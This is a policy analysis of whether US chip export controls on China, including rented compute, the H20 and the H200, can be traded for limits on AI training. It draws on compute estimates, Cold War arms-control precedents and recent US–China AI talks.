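Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains was 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on the number and size of sellers in China was 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's compute at the time, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect,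 which Epoch AI assumed was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

The Institute for Progress expects smuggled chips to have a 7 per cent share by the end of 2027. That would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, no more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already delivered by the end of 2025. Either the institute expects smuggling to almost stop, or it started from a lower estimate of past smuggling.

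If Washington completely cut off both rented and smuggled chips, China would lose about 39 per cent of the compute forecast for 2027. *Recursive Self-Denial*, dated 2 December 2026 and published by the research firm Rhodium Group, supports a similar estimate by a different method. It compares two American policies. If Chinese firms could rent American compute through the big American cloud companies, American compute would be 7 times China's in 2027. If Washington instead enforced its rules on rental and smuggling and withdrew licences for the H200, it would be 12 times China's. Assuming the American total is the same in both cases, the stricter policy would leave Chinese firms with 42 per cent less compute.

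| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | If China's chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 17 | 5 |

By the same calculation, Chinese firms in 2030 would have 71 per cent less compute under the strict policy if domestic output grew slowly, and 40 per cent less if it grew quickly. In both cases the harm shrinks little before 2030, and certainly not by 30 per cent a year. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and losing 40 per cent of compute need not mean losing 40 per cent of its economic or military value.

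Before the November rule, Washington could also use the threat of restricting cloud rentals as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed leverage for future American action among the benefits of leaving cloud access open, along with market share and insight into what Chinese companies were doing. Washington has now imposed the restriction, although it can still offer more access later through case-by-case licences.

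### What Huawei can replace

Satellite images can help check claims about Chinese hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units to estimate that four of the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

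Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by early 2028. The 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2, so the gap is large at either end. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China's replacement of foreign chips looks much further along when measured by sales in China than by output. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take almost 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips this year. However, Washington has excluded the best foreign chips from that market, and the figure presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Institute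 for Progress put Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of all American production, a figure David Feith cited for the Hudson Institute.

Huawei's output of computing power could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory by then, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, those gaps would make Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

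In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

The need for compute is growing as well. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Chinese companies' needs grew at that pace, substitutes would have to remove 60 per cent of the harm every year to keep it level. Their needs may grow more slowly, particularly if they can do more with each chip.

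DeepSeek illustrates the progress and limits of substituting Chinese chips for Western ones. According to SemiAnalysis, in 2025 the company still answered most users' queries on Western chips, and using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. By April 2026 it had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it said that the newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

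On present evidence, the United States still has more leverage over training AI models than over running them. Running a model is easier to move to new hardware, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Evidence of large-scale training on Chinese chips is thin. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, from Hugging Face, covers the 4,000 most downloaded open models as of May 2026 and could link only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, to training on Ascend chips. Many developers disclose nothing, so others may have done the same. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, dependence on Nvidia for training is already weakening.

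### Are chips a lasting chokepoint?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes three arguments for the claim in its title. First, controls leak through smuggling and third countries. Second, developers can increasingly improve models through better algorithms instead of more hardware, as DeepSeek did. Third, the benefits of AI depend on how widely a country uses it, and small, cheap models may be enough for that.

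Chris McGuire takes nearly the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He points out that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls their biggest constraint. He regards the leaks in the controls as a policy choice that Washington could reverse.

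The evidence on hardware favours McGuire. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and its argument about wide use has little bearing on a bargain over the most dangerous training runs. Its argument about algorithms is much harder to dismiss. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for AI training, but that the best Chinese models are so far only about 6.5 months behind.

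The projected lead depends heavily on how many months each doubling of the gap adds. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so by rough arithmetic the United States has gained about 1.6 months of lead per doubling. Rhodium's strict policy would roughly double the present gap, which at the past rate would extend the American lead to only eight to ten months. But global computing power takes about nine months to double, and if doubling the gap also added nine months, the lead would reach 16 or 17 months, close to McGuire's lower figure. McGuire does not show how he arrived at his numbers, and the past rate is evidence against them.

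The past rate may not hold, though. The Institute for Progress says that Chinese laboratories have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies blocked that, the same hardware gap might produce a longer American lead. Compute may also matter as a threshold. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether a single Chinese laboratory can gather enough compute for a frontier model, whatever the national total. A laboratory just above that level would seem unaffected by controls until a frontier model required more compute than it had.

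| What to measure | Result that would favour McGuire | Result that would favour Chatham House |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models on the same tests, through 2027 | Grows towards 18 months as rented compute disappears | Stays under 10 months |
| The same lag where American companies have blocked distillation | Grows sharply | Hardly changes |
| Largest training run on Chinese chips alone | Far smaller than the American frontier | Produces a model close to the frontier |
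| China's output of high-bandwidth memory | Stays near Epoch AI's forecast | Several times higher |
| Premium on smuggled Nvidia chips | Stays high despite more domestic chips | Falls while enforcement tightens |

The lag is the most useful of these measurements, and the November rule's licensing deadline of 17 February will test it. If officials refuse most of the data centres that apply, and smuggling does not make up the difference, Chinese laboratories will lose a large part of their best hardware within months. Models take months to train, so the effect on the lag would probably not show before late 2027. A negotiator who has to value the controls sooner should use a range, from about two extra months of American lead to McGuire's 10 to 16.

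Beijing's behaviour is mixed evidence of how much chip controls hurt China. McGuire recalls that in 2024, at the only government dialogue on AI the two countries held under Biden, Chinese diplomats complained about the controls while the Americans wanted to discuss shared risks. Such persistent complaints suggest that the controls hurt. Since then, Washington has agreed to license the H200, but in August 2026 TrendForce still considered successful shipments to China highly uncertain, partly because Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the chip.

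## Deciding which controls can be given up

For most of 2026 Washington was willing to sell China a chip that Chinese companies badly wanted, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. Offering to lift a control can therefore win no concessions, even when the control hurts its target. Before talks begin, a negotiator needs to know which controls the other side would make concessions to have lifted, and which of those the negotiator's own country can lift without doing itself too much harm.

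### Three questions about a control

A control can be traded for a concession only if its holder would keep it without one. Otherwise the other side can just wait for the holder to drop it. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allied governments. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including controls on the trained weights of AI models, according to Morrison Foerster. Washington asked Beijing for nothing either time, and Beijing would have had no good reason to offer a concession for controls that Washington was dropping anyway.

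Whether a control can be given up depends partly on whether its holder could restore it and what it would have lost in the meantime. BIS can reimpose a licence requirement in a day, but that doesn't bring back goods already exported. Chips lose their importance quickly. If the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, a batch delivered today will be about a sixth as large relative to worldwide sales in two years. A lithography machine keeps making new chips for decades, so selling one by mistake does far more harm. Rented compute is the easiest to take back, because the data centre can cut off the customer.

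A control is easier to give up if its value to the holder doesn't depend on the rival lacking the item. American chip controls exist to keep China short of compute, so each chip sold there reduces their benefit. China's rare-earth licences also let Beijing see who buys the metals and for what purpose. Beijing keeps that benefit even if it approves every application, so it can ease the licences while losing little. When a control's value does depend on the rival's shortage, the holder needs something in return that reduces the danger the control was meant to address.

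### Schelling's framework

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Arms-Control Proposals* (1975). He asked how each of two countries would rank the possible outcomes for a given weapon: both have it, neither has it, or only one has it.

There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. If a country always prefers its rival to go without the weapon, only six remain. In two of them the country does not want the weapon whether or not its rival has it, perhaps because it is expensive and works badly. In another the country wants the weapon only if its rival has it, and in another only if its rival lacks it. In the last two it wants the weapon whatever the rival does, but in one it would rather both countries had the weapon than neither, and in the other it would rather neither did.

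The table shows the case where an arms treaty is most useful. Each country wants the weapon whatever the other does, but both would rather neither had it.

| | Soviet Union builds | Soviet Union forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| United States builds | Third choice for both | First choice for the US, last for the Soviet Union |
| United States forgoes | Last choice for the US, first for the Soviet Union | Second choice for both |

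Without an agreement, both countries build the weapon, because each is better off building it whether or not the other does. This leaves both with their third choice, when they could have had their second if neither had built it. A treaty can get them that second choice, but each would still be tempted to cheat, since its first choice is to be the only one with the weapon.

A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if the country building it meets two conditions. First, the country must prefer both sides having the weapon to being the only one without it. Otherwise, its rival can refuse the bargain and expect it to give up the weapon anyway. Second, it must prefer neither side having the weapon to both having it. Otherwise, it will not give up the weapon even if the rival agrees to the bargain. Only two of the six rankings meet both conditions: the one in the table, and that of a country that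 wants the weapon only if its rival has it.

The same two conditions apply when Washington offers to lift an export control in exchange for a limit on AI. If China refuses the limit, Washington must prefer keeping the control to lifting it. Washington must also be better off with the limit and no control than with the control and no limit. Many American officials would probably agree that the first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on how well the limit works, and people who see the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China would say it doesn't.

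Preferences can also change during the talks, because a programme gains supporters as a government spends money on it. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that limited arms racing, combined with an offer to negotiate, played an important role in producing the ABM, INF and START treaties, though it concedes that causes are hard to establish. The record of four American programmes is more mixed.

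### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack. An amendment to block it failed in the Senate that August on a tied vote. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November, and the administration argued that its negotiators needed Safeguard to bargain with.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It limited each country to two anti-missile sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. On the same day they signed a five-year freeze on offensive missile launchers, which Washington had insisted on as part of the bargain.

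Safeguard appears to have worked as a bargaining chip. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson that there was nothing wrong with missile defences, since they saved lives. By the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on missile defences alone. But Moscow had already scaled back its own system, which had technical problems, and it was probably more worried about American technology in general than about Safeguard.

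The American threat may also have been close to a bluff. The only American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, even though the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. In Schelling's terms, the House preferred to go without the weapon even if its rival had it. The vote doesn't prove that the threat was a bluff, since one site was worth much less than the 12 Nixon had planned. Soviet leaders could not know in 1970 what Congress would do, and the threat worked even though it was doubtful.

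### Cruise missiles in SALT

After the 1972 agreements, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. The armed services were lukewarm, but in 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, urged the Pentagon to keep the programme going as a bargaining chip.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok in November 1974 to a combined ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. The Soviets wanted long-range cruise missiles to count towards it. Kissinger discussed a compromise in Moscow in January 1976, but the Pentagon opposed it and Ford let the matter drop in an election year. Kissinger reportedly complained later that he hadn't expected the military to fall in love with the cruise missile.

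President Jimmy Carter made the cruise missile even harder to trade away in June 1977, when he cancelled the B-1 bomber and decided to put cruise missiles on older bombers. SALT II, which he and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, allowed each existing bomber to carry 20 of them. A protocol barred the deployment of long-range ground- and sea-launched versions, but only until the end of 1981. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

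Kissinger's complaint leaves out how much the weapon had improved. Small jet engines and terrain-map guidance had made it accurate and fairly cheap, so the Pentagon had good reasons to want it. Whichever explanation is right, the United States had started the programme partly to trade it away and within a few years was no longer willing to.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that it would both deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. Of the 572, 464 would be ground-launched cruise missiles and the rest Pershing II ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe.

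In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. But on 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

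NATO's deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe in the 1980s is the best evidence that a bargaining chip can work. European governments went ahead with it despite huge protests, so Moscow had little reason to think NATO was bluffing. NATO had also said from the start what it would accept in return for giving up the missiles.

The main rival explanation is Gorbachev, who took office in March 1985, 16 months after the American missiles arrived in Europe. In those 16 months, Moscow had offered nothing close to Reagan's terms. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and repair relations with the West, and he might have withdrawn many SS-20s even without the deployment. The deployment probably explains the treaty's terms better than it explains the timing, because without American missiles in Europe, Moscow would have had nothing comparable to receive in return.

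Some in NATO also came to want to keep these missiles. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe until 1987, objected to removing them because he thought Europe's defence needed them even if the Soviet Union removed its SS-20s.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative at Reykjavik

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, in March 1983. Robert McFarlane, a White House official who helped to launch it, hoped to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles, but Reagan did not. By 1986 the two governments' positions on space-based defences seemed irreconcilable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*.

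At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and the two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Reagan had offered to share the finished missile defence system with the Soviet Union. If he meant it, he preferred both countries having such a system to neither having one, and a leader with that preference cannot use the weapon as a bargaining chip. Gorbachev did not believe the offer and said the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

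Reagan's refusal to trade SDI may have done less harm than it seemed to at the time. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and the START treaty of July 1991 cut strategic weapons without limiting SDI. Reagan's supporters conclude that keeping SDI led Moscow to agree. Others note that Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev they could overcome the system cheaply, which gave him less reason to make concessions to have it removed. If they are right, SDI was most useful as a bargaining chip at about the time Reagan refused to trade it.

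Critics of bargaining chips in the 1970s argued more generally that if a government insists on equal forces and builds new weapons while it negotiates, its rival has a reason to build too. The agreed ceiling, they said, then rises to fit what both have built. The Vladivostok ceiling was so high that neither country would have had to cut much. The Busan truce has a similar weakness, because much of what the two governments traded was controls they had only just created.

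### The H20: magnets for chips

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits in the American chip rule of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In mid-July the company said the US government had promised to grant the licences.

The reversal probably had several causes. The sales were part of the June deal for rare-earth licences, according to CSIS. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also lobbied Trump, and some officials argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Of these, only the rare-earth deal was an exchange with Beijing.

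In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. This was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control act forbids fees for licence applications. It also undermined the security argument for the controls, because the payments do not reduce the danger from chips that help the Chinese military.

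Washington got its faster rare-earth licences but almost no revenue. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, of which a 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

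### The H200: a larger concession for less

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales.

In January 2026, BIS put the policy into a rule that moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule limited shipments to half the volume sold in the United States. Sellers had to certify that American customers would not face shortages, and buyers had to have procedures for keeping out forbidden users. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, so they had to enter the country on their way from Taiwan to China. This let the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, and it no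 longer had to defend a charge on exports.

Washington approved chip sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The limit for each company was 75,000 chips according to *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026), and up to 100,000 according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The total allowance was therefore roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips.

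Very few H200 chips reached China at first. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

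Sales then rose before stopping. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

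At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, or roughly a tenth of the lower estimate of the allowance. Each H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so they would add less than 2 per cent to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress thought China had access to in October.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports a much larger number, citing two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia's figures should have included licensed shipments there, unless the company had not yet counted them as sold. Middlemen may have bought some of the chips elsewhere, or the 600,000 figure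 may be wrong, so Nvidia's revenue is the safer guide.

### Why Beijing held back

Chinese companies want the H200. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. The companies had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

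Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and it seems to be allowing foreign chips for the work that domestic ones do worst while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese makers.

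The price Chinese companies would pay for a chip is a poor measure of what their government would concede for it. Beijing might make some concession for enough H200s to train a few large models. It has shown little interest in unlimited sales, which would hurt the domestic industry it is trying to build.

Washington's two chip policies also conflict. James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A single overseas data centre with 10,000 H200s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 158 million, 13 times the threshold in the November rule on rented compute. So if a Chinese company kept its chips abroad, the data centre's suppliers may now need another American licence.

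H200 sales of $2.4 billion brought Washington at most $600 million in tariff revenue and no limit on Chinese AI. At the Beijing summit in May, the two leaders discussed shared safety standards but did not agree on any, and the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up, according to Stan. Neither government has described the AI dialogue they discussed in September as something offered in exchange for the chips.

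Washington's one lasting mistake as a bargainer was to allow the sales without requiring anything from Beijing on AI. That will make it harder to offer the same chips as a reward for accepting a ceiling on training. Defenders of the sales can say that Washington gave up little, since few chips were delivered, and that it aimed to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's systems, but Beijing frustrated that aim too.

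### Does trading controls destroy their credibility?

CSIS objects that allies will hesitate to join the next control if Washington traded away the last one. Allies also worry about being left with the costs of a joint control after Washington changes course. Rivals, too, have reason to doubt the next claim that a measure is essential to national security. The H20 chip is a good example, because Beijing could reasonably conclude that squeezing the supply of magnets would work again.

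CSIS adds that Washington lost the use of export controls by bargaining over them, because officials effectively paused all new controls affecting China after Busan. The November rule on rented compute has since weakened that claim. There is clearer evidence of harm to allied trust in the Dutch complaints about the H200.

A control that nobody would ever lift gives the other side no reason to change its behaviour. If Beijing expects the chip controls to stay whatever it does about dangerous AI, accepting a limit would constrain it without bringing anything in return. Its best course would be to replace American chips as quickly as possible.

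Cooper similarly argues that rivals negotiate over nuclear weapons when a limit serves their own interests, and that Russia and China have little reason to restrain an arms race in which only they are racing. He proposes a small American build-up, starting with 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles, alongside an offer of equal limits. He also wants Washington to make clear that it seeks a stable balance, not dominance.

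His argument only partly carries over to chips. The United States can add warheads to its missiles without hurting a Dutch company, but when Washington creates a chip control for leverage, foreign suppliers lose business, and they would be right to resent it. This is a strong reason not to create new controls in order to trade them away, but a much weaker reason never to lift an old one.

CSIS's own standard allows this, because a verified Chinese ceiling on dangerous AI training would be the kind of change in behaviour that used to justify adjusting a control, whereas a shipment of magnets would not. But a government can afterwards describe almost any concession as a response to better behaviour, so it needs to state its conditions in advance.

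In 1979, NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe and, on the same day, to offer Moscow talks on limiting them. Few allies could therefore feel betrayed when Washington later traded the missiles away. Washington could similarly consult the allies that enforce related controls, then publish which limits on AI it would accept in exchange for relaxing a chip control. Beijing would treat the published terms as an opening bid and try to get more for less, but that is probably a smaller problem than leaving it to guess whether any concession would be enough.

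### Sorting the present controls

The answers to the three questions differ across the controls now in dispute. Some of these answers are uncertain, especially those about what each government would do if the other offered nothing.

| Control | Would the holder keep it for nothing? | Can the holder restore it? | Does its value depend on the rival's shortage? | Use in a bargain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
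| US licences for rented compute | Probably | Within days, but trained models remain | Yes | The best American offer |
| US limits on the H200 | Doubtful | For future sales only | Yes | Small quantities, and only for an AI limit |
| US ban on newer Nvidia chips | Probably | For future sales only | Yes | Keep |
| US affiliates rule | Doubtful | At once | Partly | Worth little, since Beijing already has the suspension |
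| Chinese rare-earth licences | Yes | At once | Only partly | Beijing can ease them cheaply |
| Chinese near-ban on minerals for the US | Doubtful | At once | Mostly | Better suited to a trade deal |

Of the American controls, the one on rented compute is the best candidate to give up. Chinese companies already rent large amounts of compute abroad, so Beijing's objection to importing H200s evidently has not stopped them from using American chips elsewhere. Renting also doesn't give them possession of the chips. Washington could loosen the control one licence at a time, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

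Cutting off access to rented compute would not fully reverse the concession, because a company could train a dangerous model in a few months and keep it. Washington should therefore offer rented compute only in exchange for a limit that covers how customers use it. Offering more compute for running existing models would be safer, though Beijing would probably value it less because Chinese chips can already do much of that work.

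The president may soon need another vote in Congress to relax some controls on chips or chipmaking tools, if the annual defence bill passes with the export-control provisions that senators want to attach. American threats to keep those controls would then be more believable, but other countries would have less reason to trust an American offer to lift them.

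## Deciding what to ask for in return

A government that lifts an export control can ask the other side to lift one of its own, to pay money or make purchases, or to accept a limit on AI. In 2025 and 2026 Washington and Beijing traded controls for controls and controls for purchases, but neither gave up a control in return for a limit on AI.

### What the two governments have paid each other

| Bargain | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave | Payment |
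|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chip-design software, ethane, H20 sales | Faster rare-earth licences | Like for like |
| Busan, October 2025 | Paused affiliates rule, lower fentanyl tariff | Paused October notices, soybean purchases, action on fentanyl ingredients | Like for like, with purchases |
| H200 policy, December 2025 | Chip licences | Nothing | Money, from a tariff on the chips |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A place on joint trade and investment boards | The same, with aircraft and farm purchases | Purchases |
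| Washington, September 2026 | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods | The same, with coal purchases | Like for like, with purchases |

Like-for-like trades are easy to draw up, as Busan showed, but they only return both countries to their positions before the latest dispute. If Washington eases its chip controls in exchange for minerals, it still faces the danger that led it to restrict the chips.

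Purchases are simpler still, because they are easy to count. At the Beijing summit China committed itself to buying 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion a year of American farm goods, according to New Kerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026). In September it added at least 10 million tonnes of coal, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The summit produced much less on rare earths. fnnews (2026) found no specific agreement, only a White House statement that China would "address" American worries about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

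George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, defends starting with farm goods because easy deals show results and build trust for harder ones (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The order of events fits his view, since an AI dialogue followed a year of bargaining over soybeans. The danger is that a president who can announce a large farm order has less need to win anything on AI. If Washington has already lifted a control in exchange for coal, it can't offer the same concession for a limit on training.

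### The AI talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while China's foreign ministry said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions. McGuire takes this as proof that Beijing wanted chips, not safety. A Chinese official could answer that Washington had asked for cooperation on a technology while trying to deny China the hardware for it.

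The two governments did better that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so either can quote it to the other. They set up no way to check compliance, and neither had to give anything up, since neither had announced a plan to hand such decisions to a machine.

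The second Trump administration discussed safety standards with Beijing in May 2026 without agreeing on any. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who would negotiate a limit on AI are therefore the ones who negotiate tariffs and soybeans. That makes it easier to link AI limits to trade measures, but also easier to exchange an AI concession for something unrelated.

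Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced two written results, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' texts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also says that the leaders agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. That difference would matter if somebody had to decide whether a clause on super intelligence covers an ordinary model that helps to hack a power grid.

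Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's account of the results, lists the AI dialogue separately from the tariff cuts and the truce. It also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

In a 10 November speech on what he hoped to get from the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

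The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described their agreement in two ways. He told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone strike on a single vehicle, but the second probably would not.

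China's account contains no military pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A negotiator should therefore treat the understanding only as a sign of what Beijing might sign.

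| Occasion | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised shared risks and Chinese misuse of AI | Protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control nuclear decisions | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue, incident channel | AI Dialogue, incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent, unwritten) | Xi urged coordination on safety and human control |

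### Pressure first, and talks on safety only

McGuire thinks Washington should not try to close a deal yet. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He says Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which strong powers protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. He concludes that Beijing will accept no real limit while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

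He proposes closing every gap in the export controls, so that the American lead grows and Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat. They would then accept limits on themselves to get limits on the Americans. Until then, he thinks talks should cover only safety and leave out export controls. He opposes loosening the controls because that would depend on Chinese goodwill. He also opposes waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would gamble on a disaster.

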